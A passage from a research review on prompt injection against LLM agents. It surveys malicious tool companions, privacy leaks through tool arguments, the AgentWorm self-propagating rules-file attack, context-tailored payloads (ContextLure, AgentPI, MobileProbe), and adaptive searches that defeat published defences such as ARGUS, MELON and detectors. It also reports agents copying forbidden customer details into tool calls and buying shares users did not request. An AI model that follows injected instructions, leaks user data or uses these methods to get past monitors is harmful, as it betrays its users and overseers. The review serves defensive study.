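
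The paper's term for these tools, "vulnerable", is misleading because the 50 tools contain no malicious code and may have no flaw of their own. The scan shows that an attacker could attach a harmful companion to them, but not how many harmful companions exist. The sample also leaves out tools that need paid accounts or a complicated setup.

Better models may not solve this. In tests of the LangChain companions with other models, those placed first entered the sequence 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% with the much weaker Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to recognize that one tool was supposed to prepare the input for another. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three models, all now old. But it fits the mechanism, since using a tool that offers relevant help is part of doing the job well.

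### Leaks through honest tools

An attacker may not need a malicious tool. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a document in the context can cause a model to put private details into an ordinary tool call.

Each session gave the model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to draft a neutral product offer. The tool had fields for these details, but the test's rules forbade sending them. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the details were needed. The pressure had six levels, from no memo to an order from a supposed compliance chief. The privacy instructions had four levels, from none to an explicit ban that took precedence over any memo. The researchers ran every combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions.

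The model copied at least one forbidden detail into the arguments in 60 of the sessions. It did so in 40 of the 90 sessions in which it was instructed to limit its use of the data. When it leaked anything, it usually leaked most of the profile, averaging 3.25 of the four details.

| Privacy instruction | Sessions that leaked (of 30) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 |
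| Do not send these four details | 14 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 8 |

The strictest instruction worked in every session with two DeepSeek models but failed in 8 of 18 sessions with three Claude models. Six sessions per model at each level are too few to rank the models. The leak rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are also probably too low, because the scoring program found no readable arguments in 10 of its 24 responses and counted those as safe. The model leaked in 5 sessions, which is 21% of the total but 36% of the 14 with readable arguments.

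A monitor that reads only the model's prose would have missed many of the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without mentioning that they were making an exception to a rule. The researchers also checked for leaks in which the customer's income influenced the offer without appearing in it, and found no sign of any in 60 calls.

Dong and colleagues captured the arguments on their own machine and never ran the tool, so no data leaked. Their result matters most when an attacker has taken over a legitimate tool. The attacker would receive the extra details without having to change the tool's description, which a scanner might check.

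### Thefts outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a real theft. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) proposes separating four grades of evidence: controlled experiments, risky behaviour in real systems or released software, confirmed incidents, and hypotheses. *Log-To-Leak* and *The Claws in Plain Sight* are controlled experiments, and the Chord scan is an experiment on real tools, using malicious companions that the researchers made.

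Confirmed incidents are cruder. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an address controlled by its developer. Earlier versions had worked as advertised. The package didn't have to trick the model, because an email tool has to receive the emails it sends.

In December 2025, Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a browser extension with more than six million users on Chrome, was collecting what people typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, along with the replies. An extension with permission to read a web page can read any conversation on it, so MCP's rules don't apply. The company's privacy policy mentioned the collection, so whether it was theft is debatable, but few users can have expected it from a product sold as privacy protection.

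In both cases the software copied what it could read and sent it elsewhere. Neither report describes the software using what it read to write a better injection into the same session, which has so far been shown only in experiments.

### Agents that talk to each other

Even a fellow agent that shares only a chat channel with its target can learn a lot, because it can read what the others post, ask questions and try again after a refusal.

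In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source agent OpenClaw, which keeps its operating rules in a text file and loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. Messages from a group chat enter the same context as the owner's instructions. If another agent persuades OpenClaw to edit the rules file, the new rules are loaded again at every restart.

The worm does this in three stages. An infected agent persuades a new one to add the worm's instructions to its rules file. The new agent carries out the instructions when it next starts, then passes them on to others in the chat. The researchers tested five models, three harmful tasks and three ways of delivering the instructions: a link to a web page, an add-on called a skill, and a direct message. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

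All three stages succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks delivered through skills worked 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. In a separate set of 90 trials, no agent had removed the instructions from the rules file after five restarts.

Separate memories didn't protect the agents in these tests, which ran on one machine but shared no files, memory or session and could only exchange messages. The infected agent could learn about its target by asking. In the direct-message version, it asked the new agent to paste back its updated rules file, compared the text word for word with the intended version, and sent corrections if they differed. A successful check gives the attacker a copy of at least part of the target's system prompt.

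It is less clear that reading the target's replies raised the success rate. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns, and the later attempts raised Kimi-K2.5's rate from 22% to 40% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 54% to 78%. But three independent attempts at the initial rates would have reached about 53% and 90%, so repetition alone could account for the gain. The comparison is rough because some combinations were much harder than others, and retrying helps less with those. It also doesn't measure the effect of adapting within an attempt.

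An attacker who infects an agent is well placed to read its session, because the agent holds its user's files and messages. One of the three harmful tasks made the agent fetch new instructions from the attacker's website each time it started, which could let the attacker change what the worm did. The trials checked that this link worked but did not test what an attacker could learn through it.

Two earlier studies gave the hostile agent a more active part in the conversation. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), Pengfei He and colleagues intercepted the messages addressed to one agent without altering any of the agents themselves. Their attacker used a language model to read each message and write misleading replies that fitted the discussion, so its instructions depended on the live exchange, as those of an attacker who reads the context would.

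In the same year, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an agent can prolong an exchange to learn more. A financial assistant consulted a remote research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering its answer. In its replies, the financial assistant revealed its chat history, system instructions and available tools. In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 staged both examples and gave no success rate, but together they show an attacker first reading an agent's context and then taking action through it.

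### Narrowing the view

The obvious remedy is to send each tool only what it needs, but it is hard to decide what that is. Li and colleagues added AirGap, a filter that trims each call's arguments to what the task requires, and three defences against prompt injection. They then repeated their attacks on ten of the susceptible tools. The figures show how often the companion harvested data.

| Defence | Companion runs first | Companion runs second |
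|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| AirGap: trims the arguments | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| Filter that removes tools the request does not need | 51.1% | 61.5% |
| Markers around tool output | 59.0% | 40.2% |
| Injection detector | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only ten tools and five attempts per position, but no defence shows a clear benefit. AirGap's failure is the most informative, because the attacker writes the tool description that the filter relies on to determine what the task needs. If the description claims that the tool compares the user's address with a search, the address looks necessary and the filter may let it through.

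Dong and colleagues avoid this problem with a monitor that sits between the model and the tool. The host's operator sets in advance which fields each tool may receive and for what purpose, and every protected item carries a record of where it came from and how the agent may use it. The monitor compares each call's arguments with the protected values and blocks forbidden matches, regardless of any claims in a memo or tool description. In a replay of calls based on 12 of their sessions, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones.

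That checks whether the program works, not how well it would do in use. The monitor recognises exact copies, planted test strings and conversions that the operator has registered, such as income to customer tier, but it would miss a paraphrase. Somebody also has to label the data, and the researchers didn't measure how much work that takes or how many useful calls the monitor would block.

Isolating tools stops them from taking each other's data directly, but the agent can still hand it over. IsolateGPT runs each tool separately and asks the user before one tool gets another's data. In all ten runs of a fare-estimation task, its planner still scheduled a malicious price calculator immediately after the real fare service. The request to share data would look sensible to the user, because a price calculator needs the price.

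Sandboxing works better against harm that depends on access to files. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach on its machine, completely stopped the attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. None of the public configurations they examined had the controls that would break the cycle of infection switched on. Sandboxing would also protect against the file access that *MalTool* describes, provided that the agent's memory and passwords are outside the sandbox, but it wouldn't stop an agent from answering questions in a chat.

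Screening tool descriptions is less effective and interferes more with the agent's work. Hu and colleagues tested several defences against their logging attack, using GPT-4o on GitHub tasks. With no defence, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time. Having a language model audit tool descriptions lowered this to 55.4%, but also reduced the agent's task completion rate by 5.6 percentage points. Repeating the user's request after the tool's text left the attack at 59.6% and reduced task completion by 4.3 points. IPIGuard, which plans the permitted tool calls in advance, left it at 60.5% and reduced task completion by 2.3 points. One detector caught 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged 86% of harmless ones.

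They recommend that the host, not the model, authorise any additional call. This seems practical for a logging tool that the user never asked for, although they didn't test it. Trail of Bits suggests that users disable servers they don't need and that hosts raise an alert when a tool's description changes. The alert would catch a harmless description that is later replaced with a malicious one, but not a description that was already malicious when the user approved the tool. Disabling a server removes its descriptions from the context, and the user loses only its tools.

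## Experiments that give the attacker the conversation

Studies have shown that hostile tools and agents can obtain parts of a user's session, but these studies rarely measure how much reading those parts helps an attacker. In other experiments, researchers directly give the attacker a conversation, a task description or a record of an earlier run, and measure how well the resulting payload works.

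### Knowing names, in 2024

An early test gave the attacker very little information. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the user's name in AgentDojo's standard message, as described earlier, and also the model's name. A wrong model name weakened the attack about as much as a wrong user name. A payload that addressed GPT-4o as Claude worked 23.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for one that named neither the user nor the model.

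Correct names barely helped. The payload worked 44.8% of the time with only the right model name and 47.7% with both names right. The second figure is 1.9 points higher than with no names, a difference of about 12 of the benchmark's 629 cases, which could be chance. The payload's position seemed to matter more. Payloads near the end of a tool's response succeeded up to 70% of the time, and an attacker who controls the tool can always write there.

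The team concluded that side information about the system or the victim helped prompt injections only marginally. That conclusion is fair for a test about names, but a name gives an agent no reason to act. An attacker who knows that the user's last transfer failed can use the failure as a pretext for requesting another one.

### One payload, written after reading

ContextLure, which Han and colleagues published in November 2026, tests pretexts of this kind. It works in four steps:

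1. The researchers took customer-service and booking dialogues from public datasets and kept those that ended with the user's task unfinished. A language model turned each one into a five-message conversation between a user and an assistant.
2. They froze the conversation. The attacker, an automated program with a fixed goal, could read it but not change it.
3. The attacker listed facts that it could cite, such as a deadline, a stated preference or a failed attempt, and chose one. Each fact had to point to the words in the conversation that supported it.
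4. The attacker wrote a single payload, which went into outside content that the agent would read. It got no feedback and no second try.

If the conversation mentions a failed transfer, for instance, the payload can describe a payment to the attacker as the way to complete that transfer. An agent that checks will find that the transfer did fail, but the claim that this failure justifies the new payment is false.

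With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, AgentDojo's own attack succeeded in 20.3% of cases and ContextLure in 33.8%. The success rate rose in all four of the benchmark's settings, including from 52.3% to 74.7% in banking and from 12.1% to 21.1% in the office workspace. On InjecAgent, it rose from 40.8% to 87.3%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 67.4% as the success rate on AgentDojo, a number its results table lists as utility under attack.

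Agents also completed both the user's task and the attacker's more often. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 16.3% of cases, up from 5.2%. In those cases, a user who looked only at the result of their own request would have seen nothing wrong.

These comparisons set a freshly written payload against fixed messages from 2024, so they provide little evidence of how much reading the conversation helps an attacker. ChatInject, which doesn't need to see the user's conversation, is a better baseline. It disguises a payload by imitating the formatting that separates the turns of a chat. It succeeded in 32.3% of AgentDojo cases and 85.8% of InjecAgent cases, 1.5 points below ContextLure on each. Han and colleagues warn that their sets of runs used different cases, providers and model versions, so a gap this small is no evidence that reading the conversation works better than good disguise, and an attacker could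 also combine the two.

### Separating reading from rewriting

ContextLure adds a fact from the conversation and rewrites the request to sound urgent or important. Han and colleagues separated the two changes by testing payloads with both, with either one alone, and with neither. They repeated the test under five defences on AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Neither | Fact only | Rewriting only | Both |
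|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% |
| Injection detector | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial detector | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Instruction to ignore embedded orders | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Markers around outside content | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% |

An attacker who can't read the conversation can still write urgently, and this succeeded 38.0% of the time against an undefended agent. That is the baseline for judging an attacker who can read it. Adding a fact from the conversation to the urgent message raised the success rate by 6.6 points. The urgent wording itself added 13.4 points without the fact and 15.1 points with it, about twice the gain from reading the conversation.

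The defences show the same pattern. Repeating the user's request cut the success rate of the plainest payload from 24.6% to 2.3%, but it cut that of the rewritten payload only from 38.0% to 23.6%. Testing with the plain payload had greatly overstated the defence's effectiveness, and a better-written blind payload was enough to show this.

Facts from the conversation mattered most when the payload was otherwise plain. Against the repeated-request defence, they raised a plain payload's success rate from 2.3% to 13.3%. Against that defence and Lakera Guard, adding a fact to a rewritten payload lowered success by about two percentage points, though an attacker could leave the fact out.

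The paper gives no case counts or margins of error for this comparison, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, although ten of the twelve comparisons favour the payload with the fact. The cases also differ from those in the headline results. Under the full attack with no defence, agents completed 18.5% of the user's tasks in these cases, compared with 67.4% in the headline cases, so 44.6% and 33.8% are not estimates of the same quantity.

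A separate test compared payloads on matched cases. Payloads that pressed for quick action gained 14.9 points on 74 AgentDojo cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 28.4 points. On 198 InjecAgent cases, the gains were between 39.9 and 46.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. But the reference payload also differed in tone.

The choice of fact can matter a great deal, but its effect varies by model. Against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, urgent wording combined with a fact chosen for its bearing on the task succeeded 84.0% of the time. The same wording with facts chosen in two other ways succeeded 42.4% and 37.5% of the time. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first combination succeeded only 44.2% of the time, and all nine combinations fell between 37.9% and 49.5%. An attacker with one try and no knowledge of the model could not have known which fact to cite.

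Han and colleagues list several limits. The conversations are artificial and contain only text. The attacker always stops reading at the same point, so the study can't show when in a session an attack would work best. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of a payload's format from the effects of its tone and argument.

The design probably also makes reading the conversation look less useful than it is, because the model that wrote the conversations never saw the benchmark's tasks. A conversation about a delayed order might precede a request to summarise a calendar. An attacker who reads a real session sees the discussion that led to the current task, which should give them better pretexts.

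### Tasks the agent can't do without reading

Even with a good pretext, a ContextLure attack has to get the agent to do something extra. But when the user's request leaves details open, an attacker may only need to supply a false one. Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark around such context-dependent tasks. It has 200 cases, divided equally among five kinds of attack.

| Attack | User's request | What the payload does |
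|---|---|---|
| Action switching | Move a refund into savings | Orders the agent to pay a bill instead |
| Parameter manipulation | Send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | Adds a false correction to the total |
| Branch divergence | Transfer money only if the balance exceeds $5,000 | Misstates the balance in a text field |
| Reasoning corruption | Send a rebate to the client who paid most | Names the wrong client as the highest payer |
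| Delegation exploitation | Read a cancellation code from a payment record and use it | Reports an error in that record and proposes a transfer |

In the dinner example, the agent uses the right tool, pays the right person and follows the user's instruction, but it sends the wrong amount. Training a model to ignore orders in outside content doesn't help much, because the false total isn't an order and the agent has to get the total from somewhere.

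Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The strongest two were Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, and MELON, which compares two runs of the agent. Both reduced action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero. They did little better than no defence against the other three attacks. Progent also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking.

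Part of this contrast may come from the wording of the payloads. The paper's action-switching example opens with a crude order to disregard earlier commands, the sort of text defences are built to catch. A subtler payload might have switched the tool more often. But the result also has a structural cause, because a policy that permits transfers can't detect a wrong amount.

Few defences are designed for this setting. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the methods can't support context-dependent tasks, because they accept only actions that follow from the user's own words. Refusing to act on outside content barely lowers such a defence's score on an ordinary benchmark, but it would make the defence useless to someone who asks an agent to pay the latest bill.

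### AgentLure and the ARGUS defence

AgentLure, the benchmark that Weng and colleagues released with ARGUS, extends the idea to 320 cases by combining 40 tasks with eight kinds of attack. Five kinds resemble AgentPI's and arrive through tool descriptions, tool results or retrieved documents. The other three use stored memories, installed skills and messages from another agent.

When two of the researchers checked the cases independently, they agreed that 297 followed the guidelines. The writers redesigned the other 23.

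ARGUS rests on the idea that an agent should be free to use what it reads, provided that each important action can be traced to evidence with a legitimate origin. It keeps a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of information in the context came from, and checks actions against it:

1. **Starting the record.** When the session begins, ARGUS enters the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted. It also derives three limits from the request, which describe what the user has authorised.
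2. **Labelling what the agent reads.** ARGUS links each new document or tool result to the action that fetched it. A language model splits the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If a passage makes a doubtful claim, the model looks back through the record for something that supports it.
3. **Tracing an action.** Before the agent changes anything, for instance by making a payment, ARGUS traces every argument of the call to the passages it came from.
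4. **Removing the doubtful evidence.** If any argument depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS asks whether the benign passages alone would justify it.
5. **Checking the limits.** ARGUS asks whether the whole action stays within what the user authorised.
6. **Releasing or blocking.** An action that passes goes ahead. If it fails, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a short hint about what to verify.

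The note on the electricity bill requests a second payment as a service charge and cites a compliance policy. The agent never looked up any such policy, so ARGUS labels the claim anomalous. Only that claim supports the second payment, so ARGUS blocks it. ARGUS allows the real payment because the bill supports it. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the agent's context because deleting them in early trials made agents worse at their tasks.

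Calls that only read information pass without a check. This is sensible for preventing unwanted payments, but it does not prevent the leak described in the last section, in which a model copies private details into a search or lookup that a hostile tool receives.

Weng and colleagues compared ARGUS with eight other defences, using GPT-4o-mini both for the agent and for ARGUS's own checks.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
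|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Delimiters around outside content | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Instruction to treat content as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| InjecGuard, a detector | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| ACE, which plans before reading | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
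| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |

Delimiters gave no protection in AgentLure's tests. The attack's success rate was 5.9 points higher with them than without, a difference that could be chance with 320 cases. In ContextLure's tests, similar markers cut the full attack's success rate from 44.6% to 27.6%. The agents and tasks differed, but the payloads may also explain part of the gap. ContextLure's payloads request an extra action, which a marker can flag as out of place, while many of AgentLure's look like evidence that the agent has good reason to use, even inside the markers.

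The tool filter has a different weakness. Removing the tools that a request doesn't need stops an attacker who wants an email sent during a banking task, but not one who wants a second payment made during a payment task, because both payments use the same tool. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the tools required for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of their cases. An attacker who can read the session can choose an attack that uses the available tools instead of relying on luck to find such a case.

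MELON let through the fewest attacks, but it also blocked at least one action in 35.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent finished only 10.9% of its tasks, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop it from working.

When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 35 of the 40 tasks (87.5%) with ARGUS and 37 without it. Under attack, it completed 34.1% of its tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it. ARGUS usually prevented the harmful action, but it didn't help the agent complete the user's task.

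Removing the labelling of passages from ARGUS raised attack success to 25.0%, close to the undefended rate. Removing any other single part raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%. The defence therefore depends mainly on a language model's judgement about which passages to trust, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

Neither AgentLure nor AgentPI tests generic payloads on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the attacks' success comes from fitting the payload to the task rather than from the tasks being so open-ended. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded less often in AgentLure than in AgentDojo, where Weng and colleagues measured a success rate of 38.1%. The tasks and goals differ too much for this to show that fitted payloads are weaker, but it does mean that the case for them depends on how well they work against defences.

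### Giving the attacker ARGUS's design and its records

Weng and colleagues then tested ARGUS against attackers who knew almost everything about it. The attackers were the four people who had written the benchmark, and they received ARGUS's full design, the prompts for all its components, its blocking rules and the hints it gives the agent. For each case, they also received a record of how ARGUS had handled the original payload, including which passages it had labelled anomalous, where it had traced each argument and why it had rejected the action.

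Each writer found the component that had stopped a payload and rewrote the payload to get past it. Writers could use AI tools but had to keep the same goal and place the payload in the same kind of content. Each rewritten payload was then tested against ARGUS once.

The overall success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9% (from 12 cases to 19). Most of the increase came from messages in which one agent hands work to another, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0% (from 1 case in 40 to 6 in 40). None of the other seven kinds of attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time, and two succeeded slightly less often than before.

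Six cases are too few to estimate the true rate for handoffs reliably, but the weakness makes sense. Handoff messages, the kind a hostile co-resident agent writes, normally report what the user wants and what another agent has already agreed to do. The receiving agent often has no other source for those claims, so ARGUS has little to check them against.

This is one of the stronger tests of its kind because the attackers knew both the task and the defence, but it is still weak evidence that ARGUS is robust. Each writer produced one final version per case and couldn't revise it after seeing the new result. A program that tried hundreds of versions might find many more that work, as such searches have against other defences. GPT-4o-mini was also more than two years old by the end of 2026. A stronger model might label passages more accurately, but the agent it protects might also follow subtle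 misleading evidence more readily.

An attacker who reads the live session can also exploit ARGUS's hints. The hints go back into the agent's context, so the attacker can see why the last attempt failed and write another payload while the task is still running. Weng and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that future versions avoid hints that help an attacker. Their test gave the writers the hints from earlier runs but did not let them try again in the same session.

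One successful attack used a forged invoice and no argument. The forgery made the attacker's account number the only one available to the agent. ARGUS traced the payment to the invoice, found no contradicting evidence and allowed the payment. An attacker who controls the tool that fetches bills could do this every time. Weng and colleagues consider this a data integrity problem and suggest using signed records and checking who issued a document.

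ARGUS would also fail against a dishonest router if its checks travelled through that router, as the coding agents' automatic reviewers did.

### Watching a phone agent before attacking it

An attacker who sees what an agent is doing can also choose a better place for the payload. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mobile Probe* with agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen and tapping. Two agents with the same task may open different pages, so one may never see a payload planted in advance, and an ordinary benchmark would record that agent as safe.

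The MobileProbe system first lets the agent do its task without interference, recording every screen, every action, and the reasoning the agent writes down. It then looks for pages where an outsider could plausibly place text, such as an email or a product review, or where a tampered app could show a false dialog box. It scores each page on how relevant the page is to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how close the agent's reasoning already comes to what the attacker wants.

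MobileProbe writes a varied set of payloads for the best page and discards those that look out of place. It tests the rest on the agent and rewrites them based on how the agent responds, using up to 15 live runs for each task. The final payload is fixed, so whoever plants it doesn't need to watch the agent.

The benchmark has 83 cases across 12 apps. The three agents tested were Gemini-3.1-Pro, the same model paired with a smaller one that carries out the taps, and GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone. When a human expert chose where to put the payload, the agents missed it in 13.3%, 12.0% and 22.9% of cases. When MobileProbe used the agent's own earlier run to choose the place, they missed it in 4.8%, 3.6% and 6.0%. Using a different model's run was only a little better than relying on the expert.

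The remaining misses occurred because an agent doesn't always take the same route. An attacker watching the live session could see which route it had taken and place the payload accordingly.

The next comparison used the places MobileProbe had chosen and varied how the payload was written. The attacker gained little from seeing the page when it got no feedback.

| Payload | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini with a smaller model | GUI-Owl |
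|---|---|---|---|
| Template from an earlier benchmark | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Written once, from the screen and the task | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| PAIR, an older search method, adapted | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

A language model given the screen, the user's task and the attacker's goal did about one point better than an adjusted template on two of the agents and much worse on the third. The large gains came with repeated attempts. When Jin and colleagues removed MobileProbe's refinement step, its success rate against Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 85.1% to 28.5%.

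Some of that advantage comes from having more attempts, since the methods that wrote one payload couldn't try another. But feedback from earlier attempts also helped the searches. When MobileProbe received less detailed feedback on how the agent had responded, its success rate fell to 76.3%, and it needed an average of 11.4 runs per task instead of 7.9.

The overall success rates are probably somewhat inflated. When planted text is meant to stop the agent from finishing its task, the checking program counts any failed task as a successful attack, but these agents failed between 43% and 74% of the tasks with no attack. A false dialog box counts as successful if the agent taps the "accept" button, whether or not any harm would follow. Attacks that aimed to steal or alter data still succeeded at least 85% of the time across the three agents, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the high rates.

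Attacks on a more capable agent may also be harder to notice. When an attack on the user's data succeeded, Gemini-3.1-Pro still finished 68.1% of the tasks it could normally complete, compared with 46.4% for the weaker GUI-Owl. A user who watched only for failed tasks would miss many of these attacks.

### A test with a live observer

None of these attackers both read a running session and wrote into it. So although the experiments can show that a payload tailored to its context gets past certain defences, they can't show how often a compromised tool or a co-resident agent would succeed by reacting to events.

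These experiments are also poor at isolating the value of reading the conversation. AgentDojo's test of names and ContextLure's separation of facts from rewriting both compare payloads that differ mainly in what the attacker knew. But the first covers trivial details, and the second gives no margin of error for its estimate that a fact is worth 6.6 points against an undefended agent. An experiment would need roughly 870 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 38.0% to 44.6%. Using the same cases in both groups would usually reduce that number.

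A better experiment would compare an attacking program that sees the session as it unfolds with the same program when it sees nothing, keeping its goals, write access and number of attempts the same. The program should be free to wait, skip a session and respond to a refusal. A third condition, in which the program knows the task but can't watch the session, would separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of observation.

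AgentDojo could support this kind of experiment with a fairly small change. Its attack function now writes the payloads before the agent starts. It would instead have to receive the context so far and write each payload when the agent calls the corresponding tool.

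## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence but not to the session

In most research on stronger attackers, the attacker has more attempts and more knowledge of the defence, but can't see the live session. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the payload to overcome a particular defence, using knowledge of its design or feedback from earlier attempts. The attacker makes these revisions between runs, and the payload stays fixed during each run, whatever the user or the agent does.

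### From images to text

The method comes from image recognition. Researchers found in the early 2010s that small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Others proposed defences, tested them against the attacks then known and reported high robustness. Ma and colleagues recount that many of these defences failed as soon as somebody adapted the attack to them. In 2020, one team broke thirteen defences whose designers had already run adaptive tests, so a designer's adaptive test can also be too weak.

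Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this lesson to language models. They describe most adaptive attacks as a loop:

1. **Propose:** write one or more candidate payloads.
2. **Score:** run them against the defended system and rate the results.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising candidates.
4. **Update:** change the candidates, or the way of writing them, and start again.

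For images, an algorithm that needs little compute can do all of this, because pixel values vary smoothly and an attacker can use calculus to find which way to adjust each one. Text is harder to search, since swapping one word can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, a well-known method that uses the model's internal gradients, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune 20 tokens. The gradients may not help much. In a small test in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), GCG succeeded about 25% of the time, and a version that picked its replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time. Attackers therefore tend to let another language model write the payloads.

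### Twelve defences and a larger budget

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They distinguish three levels of access to the model: its full internals, its output probabilities, or its final output only. At every level, the attacker is allowed to know how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because the team was testing whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how efficiently.

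They used four methods. The first follows gradients, as GCG does. The second uses reinforcement learning. An attacking model proposes a payload, receives the response and a score, and revises the payload over five rounds, and training then reinforces whatever worked. The third is a search in which a language model rewrites the best earlier payloads and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per case. The fourth is a contest among people.

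Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. Two others, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret and also failed. The remaining eight guard against prompt injection by changing the prompt, training the model or filtering what the model reads. For six of these, the table shows the results of the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases, next to those of the benchmark's fixed attack.

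| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside content) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI, a detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
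| PromptGuard, a detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor, a detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against the model with no defence, so any defence added to it would also have appeared to stop every attack. The search succeeded against the undefended model in three cases out of four.

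The search columns count a case as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked, while the fixed attack got one attempt. A figure of 99% is therefore not the chance that a given payload will work in a fresh session. But most successes came early. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median case took 14 attempts, compared to 13 without a defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness. That is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, that drop is too large to attribute to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget to close the gap.

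Training did no better than prompting. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. The search took a median of 37 attempts to succeed against MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama 3.3, where it succeeded in every case. Adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 1%, but the search still succeeded 99% of the time. StruQ, another trained defence, failed in every case the team tried.

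The detectors held up slightly better, but the agent completed fewer tasks with them in place. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of the user's tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 74%. Many of the payloads that got through resembled routine office instructions, presenting the attacker's action as a logging rule or as a step the agent had to take before it could answer the user. A detector would have difficulty flagging these without also flagging real office instructions.

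These attackers couldn't watch the session they would finally attack, but they developed their attacks on the same user request used for scoring and saw the agent's responses during the search. A router would normally know the request too, but the author of a web page would not.

### Over 500 people against the same agents

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, typed a payload, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. A successful payload earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so contestants kept refining attacks that already worked.

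The contest and the automated search overlapped in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred attempted each scenario and the search ran once. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. These results suggest that one skilled person roughly matches one run of the search, and that a large group succeeds in scenarios where either would fail.

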